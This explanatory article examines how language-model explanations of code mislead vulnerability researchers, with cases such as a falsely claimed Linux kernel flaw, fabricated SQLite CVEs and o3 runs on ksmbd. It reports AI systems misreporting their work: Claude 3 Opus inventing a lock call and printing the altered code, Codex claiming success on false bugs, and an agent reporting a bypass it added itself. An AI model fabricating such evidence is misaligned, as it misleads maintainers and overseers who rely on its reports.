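# Misleading code explanations and expert overreliance in AI-assisted vulnerability research

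## How researchers read code with a model, and how explanations go wrong

Vulnerability research is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use. Most of the work is reading. A researcher reads source code, or the compiled program when the source is unavailable, guesses where it fails, tests the guess, and reports any confirmed flaws to the software's maintainers. In recent years, researchers have handed part of the reading to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model a function or a whole code base and ask for an explanation in plain English. Many of these explanations are right, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read just as well.

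### Reading, guessing and testing

Researchers now use models within working habits that they developed before models were available. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) is based on interviews with 16 experienced reverse engineers, people who work out what a program does without its original documentation and usually without its source. Each re-enacted a piece of work while an interviewer watched. All 16 started with a broad look at the program, and 15 of them listed its text strings and library calls. They then scanned the promising parts for "beacons", the study's term for familiar patterns that suggest a function's purpose without a line-by-line reading. After that they tested their guesses by running the program or tracing it closely, and used the results to guide further scanning.

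In one of the study's examples, an engineer notices a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that the destination buffer has room, and guesses that a long input could overflow the buffer. The guess is of little use until the engineer checks whether user input of unlimited length can reach that call.

Researchers now take the same steps by asking a model what a function does, what a library call guarantees, whether an attacker can reach the code and, if so, whether the flaw is exploitable, meaning the attacker can gain something by it. In *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 papers published up to July 2026. They describe models that supply readable names for functions and variables, write summaries and annotate program logic. They also list hallucination, the confident statement of invented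 facts, as a regular problem. A model's summary works as an unusually rich beacon and lets a researcher form a hypothesis in seconds. It does little harm if the researcher still tests that hypothesis, but problems start when the researcher accepts the summary instead of testing.

### The vocabulary of flaws

A *bug* is a defect that makes a program behave in a way its authors did not intend. MITRE's *CWE-416*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, contains a short example in C. The program reserves a block of memory, releases it if an error occurs, and later passes the released block's address to a logging function. This is a *use-after-free*, an error in which a program uses memory it has already released. By the time the logging function runs, the block may belong to another part of the program, so the bug can crash the program, corrupt or leak data, or at worst let an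 attacker run their own code.

*Memory safety* means that a program only reads and writes memory it is entitled to use, and the logging program lacks it. C and C++ mostly leave memory safety to the programmer. They also have *undefined behaviour*, which covers operations where the language standard places no requirements on the result. The compiler may assume these operations never happen and, for instance, delete an overflow check that only works if signed integers wrap around.

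A bug is a *vulnerability* only if it lets an attacker do something the software's security rules forbid. The logging flaw would qualify if a stranger on the network could use it to read another user's password. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, which govern how vulnerabilities are publicly numbered (a numbered entry is a CVE), behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for moving data over networks, call a real defect with no security consequence *just a bug*. Under curl's disclosure policy, a small memory leak is normally just a bug.

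*Reachability* is whether input an attacker controls can make the program run the flawed code in the state that triggers the flaw. If only a failing disk can cause the error that releases the block, no remote attacker can reach the logging flaw. A *threat model* is a project's statement of who the attacker is, what they control and what must be protected. Under the Linux kernel's threat model, for example, a crash from mounting a maliciously crafted file system image is an ordinary bug, because mounting already requires privileges.

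A *false positive* is a reported flaw that does not exist or is not as described. For example, a warning about the logging call would be a false positive if the program always exited straight after the error. A *false negative* is a real flaw that a search missed or declared absent. On August 24, 2026, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg posted that Anthropic's Mythos had no further findings to report in curl and that the list from OpenAI's Codex Security was empty. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days the security company AISLE found six more flaws that received CVE numbers. AISLE sells a competing system and benefits from publicising the comparison, but the flaws are on public record.

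Researchers also have tools that predate language models. A *static analyser* is a program that looks for flaws in code without running it, and it could flag the path from the release of the block to the logging call. A *sanitizer* is compiler instrumentation that stops a program when a memory error or another checked fault occurs. AddressSanitizer, a common one, would halt the program when the logging function read the released block, but only if some input had made the program reach that point. An input or program that triggers the claimed flaw, such as a malformed file, is called a *reproducer* or proof of concept.

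*Triage* is the work of deciding whether a report is true, new and serious. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that curl's maintainers first tag a suspected vulnerability ASSESS. They then give it either a severity level or the tag NONE, which means they treat it as just a bug.

### Four kinds of wrong explanation

An explanation can be wrong about the language, about a library, about reachability or about security significance. Each kind has two directions, since "no bug here" can fail in the same four ways as a claim that the code is broken. Some invented cases:

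| Wrong about | False claim of a flaw | False "no bug here" |
|---|---|---|
| The language | Unsigned integers overflow into undefined behaviour. (C defines them to wrap around.) | Signed integers wrap around safely. (C leaves their overflow undefined.) |
| A library | `snprintf` may omit the zero byte that ends a string. (It writes one whenever the buffer has any room.) | `strncpy` always writes the final zero byte. (It omits the byte if the source text fills the buffer.) |
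| Reachability | A long network message overflows this buffer. (An earlier check rejects every message of that length.) | Only trusted code calls this function. (A network handler calls it too.) |
| Security significance | This crash is a critical vulnerability. (Only the administrator can cause it.) | This is a harmless crash. (Any user can turn it into a write to someone else's data.) |

Researchers can check claims about C against the language standard, and claims about a library against its documentation and source. Reachability depends on the rest of the program, including callers, earlier checks and build options that may not appear in the function a researcher pastes into a chat window. Security significance depends on the threat model, which may not be in the code at all. A model that makes no mistakes about C can still be wrong about reachability and security significance, and a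 single answer may contain several of these four kinds of error.

The mix of errors has changed over time. In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) survey fabricated CVE entries, nonexistent library functions and attack paths whose steps do not connect, mostly from studies published between 2022 and 2025. They report that about 20% of the reports reaching curl's bug bounty programme in mid-2025 were low-quality AI output and only around 5% were valid. Stenberg announced the end of the programme in January 2026. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) calls the current phase "high quality chaos" and dates its start to roughly March 2026. By October, in *"ignore the slop"* (2026), Stenberg was describing AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but much too wordy.

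A model can describe code accurately in this sense and still be wrong about whether a defect is a vulnerability. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five. They judged another 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, so in most cases the scanner read the code well but misjudged what the defect meant for security. Three more were not bugs at all, and the last recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

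That last category calls for some caution, because whether a bug counts as a security issue is partly the project's decision. The curl project had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. People also misjudge security significance. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's instructions for reporters, most of what comes through the security team consists of regular bugs whose reporters did not know the kernel's threat model. According to the same document, many AI-generated reports go to great lengths to invent theoretical consequences.

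### Why the prose is no guide

Triage teams could once use the quality of a report's writing as a rough guide to the quality of its finding, because a clear, well-organised report usually came from someone who had done the analysis. Ding and colleagues argue that language models have made this guide less reliable. The reason is that a model generates a likely continuation of its input. If the input lacks a fact about the program, the model can fill the gap with a plausible substitute, in the same tone and formatting as the facts around it. For example, it may write "this function validates the length" about a function that doesn't, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the wording.

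That account fits a model answering from memory better than one that can run code, because a failed run can expose a bad guess. Even when a model can run code, readers can't tell good claims from bad by how they are presented. Each of the 45 OSS-Scanner findings came as its own report with a reproducer, and many had a proposed patch. The backwards finding came in the same bundle as the five confirmed ones. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but not, on its own, that the misbehaviour breaks a security rule.

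How much damage a wrong explanation does depends on the reader, and four terms describe what can happen between the two.

*Overreliance* means accepting model output more often than its accuracy warrants. A researcher who accepts 95 of 100 answers when only 80 are correct has accepted at least 15 wrong ones. *Automation bias*, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a reviewer sees "not exploitable" and never opens the calling function. *Anchoring* is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgement. Someone who has read that a bug is critical may rate it "moderate" when the evidence supports "none". Anchoring also happens without a machine, and Ding and colleagues note that human analysts under time pressure anchor on the first plausible hypothesis.

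*Sycophancy*, by contrast, is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. A researcher who asks "why is this a use-after-free?" has already suggested the answer, and may get a confident explanation of a flaw that doesn't exist. In a 2024 experiment, models produced vulnerability reports about harmless code, behavior that Ding and colleagues classify as sycophancy. Sycophancy and anchoring can reinforce each other, because the model repeats the researcher's hunch in what looks like an independent opinion.

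### Making a claim and refuting it

A model can produce a vulnerability claim in seconds, but refuting one usually takes longer, partly because it often means proving a negative. Ding and colleagues break a typical memory-corruption claim into four conditions that must all hold: attacker-controlled input enters at a public entry point, it flows to a dangerous operation without an effective check, realistic circumstances trigger that operation, and the buffer is too small for the input. A sceptic has to disprove only one condition, but that can require showing that no path through the program, under any supported configuration, carries the input to the dangerous operation, whereas someone defending a true claim needs only one working reproducer.

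The same authors propose a measure based on this breakdown, the Deductive Coverage Score. If a claim needs *k* conditions and the report offers concrete evidence for *g* of them, such as a line of code or an execution trace, then

DCS = *g* / *k*.

A report with evidence for two of the four conditions scores 0.5, and the reader knows which two still need evidence. The score measures whether evidence is present, not whether it is correct. A report with four precise but misread code references would score a perfect 1, so someone would still have to read the code.

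In September 2025 the curl project's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, from people with and without AI help. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several members, and that most reports turned out not to describe a security problem. At three or four a week, the 45 findings in OSS-Scanner's single email amounted to about three months of reports. Stenberg added them to the public tracker over several days to ease the load, and eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed 13 days after the email.

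Some errors take more work to refute than others. If an explanation depends on a library function that does not exist, a text search can refute it in under a minute. Claims about reachability and significance, which require knowledge from outside the function, take far longer to check. Projects can also shift this work to the person making the claim. The Linux kernel developers require a reproducer with every security report, and they hold that an issue nobody can reproduce is not a security bug. Even so, they describe an overload of AI-assisted reports that sometimes forces maintainers to ignore such reports, so a wrong report can also keep a correct one from being read. A false "no bug here" leads to no report, so maintainers have nothing to check.

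People who work with these models disagree about how much the errors matter. Some hold that no explanation should be believed until a check outside the model confirms it. Others regard wrong explanations as noise that good filtering can reduce to a tolerable level. Still others think current models are already accurate, and that the main problem is a shortage of people to review and fix what the models find.

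## The case for believing nothing until it is checked outside the model

The strictest of these views treats everything a model writes about a program as a hypothesis. Its supporters are not hostile to language models, and several build or teach with them. Stephen Sims teaches exploit writing at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. His *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* distinguishes a lead, which is worth investigating, from a validated finding, which someone has tested and proven. To turn a lead into a finding, the tester has to name the input the attacker controls and the security boundary the attacker crosses, give steps that reproduce the behaviour, and demonstrate the impact. A polished report with a severity rating and a reasonable-looking proof of concept is still a lead until someone has done that work.

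### Why plausibility is not proof

A model fills gaps in its input with plausible substitutes, so its explanation can closely fit the patterns of other code and still be wrong about the program at hand. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* makes the same point: "plausibility is not proof". XBOW sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion that findings need automated validation.

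XBOW gives an example from Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises mail with phones. An AI agent flagged odd login behaviour as possible SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a database command. A separate program then sent requests that would delay the server's response if the injection worked, and compared the response times with those for harmless requests. XBOW reported the flaw only after the delay proved consistent and reproducible. The agent's finding was correct, but before the timing test it looked the same as a false positive.

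XBOW also argues that no improvement in reasoning can fix this, because even a perfect reasoner has not observed the running system. That seems too strong for questions about source code. A function's code shows whether it takes a lock, and a careful enough reader will get it right. Many agents can also run programs now, but then the evidence is the run itself, not the agent's account of it. *AnyPoC* (2026) found that in its tests, about half of the reproducers from ordinary coding agents were invalid, and OpenAI's Codex almost always claimed success when the bug report it was working from was false.

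A plausible verdict does carry some information, and it is possible to estimate how much by showing a model the same function before and after a patch. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, did this with 64 pairs of functions, each pair built around a known use-after-free. GPT-5.5 classified 60% of the functions correctly, but it also called 49% of the patched ones vulnerable. Together these figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the functions that really had the flaw. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "vulnerable" multiplies the odds of a flaw by

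P(verdict | flaw) / P(verdict | no flaw) = 0.69 / 0.49 ≈ 1.4.

A researcher who started at even odds should end up about 58% confident, far less than the wording of the models' explanations suggests. The models in this test saw only an extract of the code and could not run it, so an agent with the whole repository may well do better.

Even when a model's verdict is correct, its explanation may be wrong. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the explanations of ten models with root causes verified by human experts. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) were based on the wrong cause. Some of the models were old or small, but Grok-4 did only somewhat better than average. Under the simpler of two prompts, 30.5% of its correct verdicts were based on the wrong cause, compared with 34.6% for all ten models. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable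 but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which the explanation described as good practice. A developer who followed that explanation would probably change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

The Carnegie Mellon group behind the 64 pairs also tested whether a second model could check the first. They had models write out their reasoning in a fixed format, so that a rule-based program could compare each step with the code. Errors in the reasoning were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. A language model judging free-form explanations as a whole found no error in 87% of the cases where the rule-based program found one. The paper's headline figure, that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, deserves more caution. In its breakdown by model, between 19% and 34% of answers contained unverifiable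 claims, and only Claude Sonnet 5 regularly cited outside facts such as CVE numbers.

### Claude 3 Opus and the missing lock

The best-known case of an expert believing a wrong explanation began on March 8, 2024, when Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, posted on X that the company's new model, Claude 3 Opus, had identified a Linux kernel vulnerability. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the exchange that followed. Clinton had asked the model to act as a cyberdefence assistant and look for a class of vulnerability, which he called "trivial prompting" in the post. Google's Project Zero team had described the flaw a month after the model's training data ended, so the model could not simply have repeated Google's account.

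The flaw, CVE-2023-0266, is in the kernel's sound code. Two routes lead to `snd_ctl_elem_write`, a function that changes a sound setting. On the ordinary route, an earlier function takes a lock that keeps other threads from altering the same data. The other route, used by 32-bit programs, skips that earlier function and so never takes the lock. To find the flaw, a reader has to compare the two routes across two files.

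Sean Heelan, whose Oxford doctorate was on generating exploits automatically, gave Opus both files. The output did not mention the unlocked route, and the bug it reported was a false positive, because the function it blamed, `snd_ctl_ioctl`, takes the required locks. Clinton replied that the analysis was imperfect and needed some prompt engineering, and that the model found the problem about half the time. Heelan answered that it had not found the problem at all. The chat Clinton had shared described something other than CVE-2023-0266 that did not appear to be a bug, and the patch it proposed was also wrong.

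On March 11 Clinton wrote that the original post was "written for a broad, non-expert audience; sorry for the churn". Clinton thus conceded that trivial prompting was not enough and that the results varied from run to run. The Stack does not quote Clinton conceding that the reported bug was not real. Alex Matrosov, chief executive of the firmware security company Binarly, told Clinton that the entire analysis was wrong, and in the same exchange called Claude 3 the best model so far for code analysis.

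Heelan published a set of demonstrations in *claude_opus_cve_2023_0266* that anyone could rerun. In one, Opus reviewed both files, made seven observations about locks, and concluded that the code appeared to use them correctly. Heelan then asked whether the unsafe route takes the lock. Opus correctly traced the first four steps in the chain of calls, but at the fifth it said that `snd_ctl_elem_write` takes the lock by calling `down_write`. The function makes no such call. When Heelan asked to see the code, Opus printed the function with the call added. Heelan notes that even if the call had been there, it would have come too late in the function to prevent the flaw.

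This episode involved an old model, so it is no guide to what a model of late 2026 can find in the kernel. It matters because an expert believed the explanation. According to a National Cryptologic Foundation biography, Clinton had spent more than a decade at Google and led infrastructure security for Chrome before joining Anthropic. Someone with that background could have checked the claim by opening the file, where a text search for `down_write` would have exposed the invented lock in seconds. Clinton worked for the company that was launching the model, and also knew that this code contained a real flaw, which may have made a report of a locking bug there look like a match. One case cannot show how often experts make this mistake, but experience alone did not prevent it here.

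### Invented entries in the government's database

Heelan publicly corrected the Opus claim within days, but a wrong explanation does more damage once it has a CVE number. On July 29, 2026, Richard Hipp, the creator of the SQLite database engine, began receiving emails from security analysts about fictitious vulnerabilities in SQLite. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) counted many dozen CVE entries, and none in a random sample were valid.

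The next day, the security company JFrog published *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), which traced the entries to a newly created GitHub repository. Of the 55 advisories that the repository's account had published, 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug. For six of the SQLite entries, JFrog's researchers compared the claims with the source code of the named version, built that version in isolation, and ran the advisory's proof of concept under AddressSanitizer. None of the six triggered a memory error.

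The entries gave specific details that were wrong. CVE-2026-51302 described a use-after-free in a function that SQLite's developers added in mid-2025, more than two years after the version named in the entry. The release step it described only puts a number back in a list for reuse, so it leaves no freed memory to misuse. Another entry cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long. A third listed the flaw as fixed in a new release, but the supposedly repaired file had not changed between the two releases. That entry's proof of concept was also not valid SQL.

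These entries nevertheless reached the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the catalogue run by the US standards institute NIST, with severity scores as high as 9.8 out of 10. The software company Red Hat briefly gave CVE-2026-51302 a 10. Berger explains that anyone can submit a vulnerability through MITRE's public form, that NIST cut back its detailed analysis in February 2024, and that no step requires a reproducer. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) describes an honour system in which the organisations that assign numbers often lack the money or software to verify what they receive. Hipp says MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on July 31.

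JFrog's evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is weaker than its evidence that they are false. It relies partly on GPTZero, an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. False entries also predate this batch. By 2024 a GitHub page called *bogus cves* was already collecting them, and curl's maintainers were dealing with fabricated reports. Who or what wrote the advisories matters little to the case for checking them, because the functions and lines they cite are missing either way.

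A false CVE entry is dangerous because researchers use the database to check other claims. Someone who doubts a model's account of a flaw may find a matching CVE and count it as independent confirmation, although the entry may itself be an unchecked explanation. Researchers also use known flaws to look for similar ones elsewhere, so an invented flaw leads them to search for a pattern that never existed. Berger adds that an AI agent assigned to fix a fabricated CVE may patch code that has nothing wrong with it.

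Invented entries could also distort research on the models. Lu and colleagues note that most current benchmarks take NVD descriptions as ground truth. If a benchmark included an invented entry, a model that correctly found no flaw would be marked wrong. Benchmarks that require a link to the commit that fixed the flaw, as theirs does, would probably have excluded JFrog's 54 entries, since an invented flaw has no fix to link to.

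Readers can also overcorrect. Hipp advised that people can probably assume new SQLite CVEs are fake. That is understandable after such a week, but a reader who applied the same rule to the whole repository would have dismissed the one real bug. On a strict version of this view, readers should not accept either "fake" or "critical" until the claim has been checked outside the model.

### Pursuing a lead without believing it

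The main objection is that rejecting every unproven claim would leave many real flaws unfixed. Some flaws are easy to see in the source but hard to trigger. A missing lock may matter only when two threads access the same data within a few microseconds of each other, and a researcher could spend a week failing to reproduce a real vulnerability. For some questions there may be no practical test. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) gives examples such as whether an external parser is safe, or whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects the version in use, where a suitable verifier is too hard to build or the evidence is hard to formalize.

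The rule limits what a researcher may assert or act on, but they can still investigate any lead without believing it. XBOW wants its models to explore aggressively and treats everything they produce as tentative. *Revelio* (2026), a system that searches large code bases for memory errors, instructs its model to keep a hypothesis as at least plausible if it "cannot definitively prove it wrong". A 58% chance of a use-after-free easily justifies an afternoon of testing, and so does a 5% chance if the flaw is serious enough. Neither justifies a public report that takes up the maintainers' time.

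This answers most of the objection, at least for claims that a flaw exists. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a 2026 essay from the security institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, argues that an agent should deliver a working proof of concept with its text, because text alone only overloads reviewers. It also argues that flaws an agent misses leave defenders no worse off than before. That holds only if nobody assumes code is safe because the agent reported no flaw. A researcher who reads "this path is safe" and moves on has believed an unchecked claim. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, make the same point about explanations that dismiss warnings.

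Checks outside the model can also fail. In *PoC-Gym* (2026), some generated exploits passed an automated runtime test without ever reaching the vulnerable code, in some cases because they simulated the flaw. Someone therefore has to look at what the test measured, which adds to the time each lead takes. A team with 500 leads and time to test 50 has to choose which to test, and if it relies on the model's explanations to do so, it is already trusting them somewhat.

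## The case for treating wrong explanations as noise to filter

A team that cannot test every lead might regard the wrong ones as waste, not as a danger. Sean Heelan, who had publicly corrected the claim about Claude 3 Opus, took this position about a year later. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, from May 2025, describes putting the same question to a model 100 times and finding a new Linux kernel flaw among mostly useless answers. In reply to a sceptical reader, Heelan compared this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds a target huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and keeps the few that make it crash. Nobody minds that nearly all the inputs achieve nothing, because software discards them. Heelan wrote that "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense" as long as there is a good enough way to verify the answers.

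Like the strict view, this view starts from the premise that an unchecked answer proves nothing, but it treats wrong answers as much less harmful. The comparison with fuzzing is about how to use the output, but Heelan thinks language models analyze programs much more like human code auditors than like fuzzers.

### One hundred runs of o3

The target was ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. While auditing it by hand, Heelan had found a use-after-free, CVE-2025-37778, which became the benchmark. The flaw is in the code for Kerberos, a network login system. If a client logs in again on an already valid session, the server frees the session's user record and calls a function that should supply a new one. That function can return without doing so, and later code then uses the freed record.

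Heelan gave OpenAI's o3, then a new model, about 3,300 lines of code covering the handler for session setup requests, the functions it calls up to three levels deep, and the code that receives requests and passes them on. The model had no tools and could not run anything. The prompt described the server and its threat model, asked for use-after-free flaws, and urged the model to report nothing rather than a false positive. Heelan had not tested whether that wording helped, and likened writing it to "saying a prayer".

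In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times and reported no bug 66 times. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report, but the difference hardly changes the result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan calls o3's result a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, though with counts this small the gap could be chance.

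The set-up also favoured the models. Heelan told them which kind of flaw to look for, and included three levels of function calls because the known flaw required that many.

A success rate of 8% sounds poor, but repetition makes up for a lot. If each run has probability *q* of finding a flaw, then *n* independent runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At *q* = 0.08, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding the flaw and 36 runs have a 95% chance.

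Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for every SMB command, about 12,000 lines in all, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw once. At a rate of 1%, a 95% chance of finding the flaw would require about 300 runs, and a batch of 100 would miss it more than a third of the time. While reading the other outputs, Heelan found a report of a flaw new to him, CVE-2025-37899. Willison (2025) says in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, a summary of the experiment, that this flaw appeared in one of the 100 runs. Heelan's post does not give a count.

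Newer models also do worse when they have more code to read. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested several models on a known flaw in the OpenBSD operating system's networking code, with eight runs each. Given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong function every time. Given only the flawed function, it described at least two of the flaw's three components in all eight runs. A researcher who doesn't know where the flaw is would have to ask about every function separately, and each question could produce another false report. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, also argues that a successful demonstration on a known flaw means little without the number of false positives.

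### A user record released too early

The new flaw is in the code that logs a client off. It depends on two threads, meaning two strands of the server's work that run at the same time. The report from o3, which Heelan reproduces, describes the following sequence:

1. SMB lets a client attach a second connection to a session it has already opened. Both connections then share one session record, which contains a pointer, `sess->user`, to a separate user record.
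2. The client sends an ordinary request, such as a file write, on the second connection, and thread A starts work on it. Thread A adds one to the session record's reference count, a tally that stops the kernel from releasing the session record while someone is using it. Nothing protects the user record in the same way.
3. Before A finishes, the client logs off on the first connection, and thread B handles the logoff. B waits for requests on its own connection to finish, but not for requests on the second.
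4. B releases the user record, then sets `sess->user` to NULL, a value that means the pointer leads nowhere.
5. A follows `sess->user`. If it does so between the release and the change to NULL, it reads memory that may already belong to something else. If it does so afterwards, it follows an empty pointer and crashes.

NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* confirms the central point, that another connection's thread may still be using the user record. In a copy that the developer Kalashnikov prepared for an older kernel, the fix removes four lines from the logoff handler, so logging off no longer releases the record.

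This took substantial code reading, because the flaw is visible only when more than one connection is considered at a time. The flaw was also similar to the benchmark one, since both release the same user record too early, and the prompt had asked for that type of error. Heelan's post does not demonstrate the report's further claim that the bug leads to arbitrary code execution in the kernel.

### Hours per true finding

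In the smaller experiment, o3 produced 8 true reports and 28 false ones. Its precision, the share of reports that are true, was therefore 8 / 36, or 22%. If a person needs *t* hours to judge each report and the precision is *p*, then

hours per true report = *t* / *p*.

At half an hour per report, that comes to about 2 hours and 15 minutes. All eight true reports describe the same flaw, so a reader who recognises the first gains little from the other seven.

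Heelan estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50 for the larger experiment. If each report takes half an hour to check, which is only an assumption, a reader would spend roughly 25 hours for every true finding. Heelan could walk a colleague through the first flaw's code path in 10 minutes, and at that speed the time falls to about 8 hours. The curl team's assessments take from hours to days, and at two hours a report the total is 100 hours. The 25-hour estimate is too high if Heelan's 50 includes runs that reported no bug, since those take seconds to read.

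Finding a remotely reachable flaw in the Linux kernel is worth three working days, at least to a professional who chose to spend them, but that is far too much time to ask of a volunteer maintainer who receives all 50 reports by email. The case for tolerating noise therefore depends on the person who runs the model also doing the filtering. The calculation also leaves out the 66 "no bug" answers, which take almost no time to read but would mislead anyone who asked only once.

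### An expert's fix that fell short

Heelan had already proposed a fix for the Kerberos flaw by the time o3 reported the logoff one. The patch, *ksmbd: Fix dangling pointer in krb_authenticate*, set `sess->user` to NULL immediately after the record's release so that the pointer no longer led to it. The kernel's maintainers merged the patch.

The logoff handler already set the pointer to NULL, but o3's report showed why it was still vulnerable. Reading that report, Heelan realised that the Kerberos fix had the same gap, because a thread serving a second connection could use the record after its release but before the pointer changed. Heelan had used a second SMB connection to trigger an earlier ksmbd flaw, but hadn't thought of it here.

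Heelan's second patch, *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in kerberos authentication*, removes the early release. If the session already has a user, the server now compares that user with the one logging in and refuses the login if they differ. The remaining flaw has its own CVE number, and NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail* gives its publication date as May 20, 2025.

Heelan then reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw. Some contained the same mistake about the fix, while others included the correct explanation that setting the pointer to NULL was not enough, because two connections can share a session. Experts can thus use a model's explanation to correct their own mistakes, and the maintainers who accepted the patch could have done so here too. But the reports contradicted one another, and Heelan recognised the better ones only after learning the answer from the logoff report.

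Heelan says that using o3 from the start would have led to a better fix "in theory", but was not sure of having the diligence to read each report closely enough to spot the right solution among so many false positives. Someone who expects 49 reports in 50 to be wrong has good reason to skim, and could miss a useful sentence in a report that otherwise looks like the rest. Automatic testing might not have helped, because an input that triggers the original flaw over a single connection could stop working after the inadequate fix.

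### What the filter has to catch

A fuzzer's results can be checked automatically because the program either crashes or does not. The o3 experiment produced prose, which Heelan had to filter himself. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), Heelan set a stricter condition for trading computing power for results, requiring a verifier that is accurate, fast and does not involve a human.

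Writing exploits meets that condition. Heelan had agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 attack a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. In some tasks, the exploit had to open a command shell. The test program waited for a network connection that the interpreter could not normally make. If the connection arrived, the exploit had worked, so nobody had to rely on an agent's explanation. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits, and most challenges took them less than an hour.

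An Opus 4.5 agent had also found the QuickJS flaw itself, but the post doesn't give the number of false reports the agent produced, so the triage calculation can't be repeated for that model. Heelan promised a further post on o3's performance across all the ksmbd flaws, but the list of posts on his site still did not include one in June 2026.

Searches for memory errors can come close to this standard. In the podcast episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes running Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox and keeping only inputs that crashed a separate copy built with AddressSanitizer. Anthropic sent Mozilla 122 of them, and Mozilla confirmed every one as a bug.

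Carlini had no such check for flaws in web publishing software, so a second instance of the model criticised each report first. In a common false positive, the agent added a login bypass for its own debugging, then reported it as a vulnerability after the software running the agent had condensed its working notes several times. The critic could catch this by testing an unmodified copy of the publishing software. Carlini still reviewed the most serious reports by hand afterwards, fearing that "the model is just going to lie to me".

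A mediocre check is less useful than it sounds because true reports are rare. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk by an XBOW researcher, gives the standard medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The same reasoning applies to Heelan's ratio. Suppose one report in 50 is true, and a check passes 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. Out of 50 reports, it will pass on average 0.9 true ones and 4.9 false ones, so about five in six of the reports that pass are still wrong. If the check passes only 1% of false reports, nearly two-thirds of the reports that pass are true.

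Even after a second model tries to disprove the findings, most of those that remain may be wrong. PentesterLab (2026) describes a team whose agents produced about 80% false positives. Adding an agent to refute the findings reduced that to around 60%. A reader would then go through about 2.5 reports per true finding, down from five.

A strict check, by contrast, discards real flaws that are hard to trigger, probably including CVE-2025-37899, which depends on timing. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce known kernel flaws. One model reproduced 55.3% of the flaws that did not depend on timing and 20.8% of those that did. At the lower rate, a filter that required a reproducer would have rejected Heelan's best finding about four times in five. The alternative is to keep unreproduced reports for a person to read, which would take closer to the original 25 hours.

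Reports have become more accurate since the o3 experiment, but a crash test still doesn't show whether a bug is a vulnerability. By Carlini's recollection, only about 22 of the 122 Firefox bugs received CVE numbers, so even though every report was of a real bug, Mozilla had to assess between five and six reports for each CVE it assigned.

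## The case that current models are accurate and human review is the shortage

When Heelan searched ksmbd with o3 in 2025, much of the work was discarding false reports. Anthropic and several of its partners hold that most of what the best models of 2026 report is true, and that there are too few people to confirm the reports, pass them on and write the fixes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, argues that finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them is now slower.

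If current models are accurate, a researcher who believes a model's explanation will usually be correct. Outside reviewers have now checked thousands of findings, so the evidence is better than a few demonstrations, but most of the figures come from the company that sells the model.

### Two rates from Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model on open-source projects, and by May 22 it had collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical.

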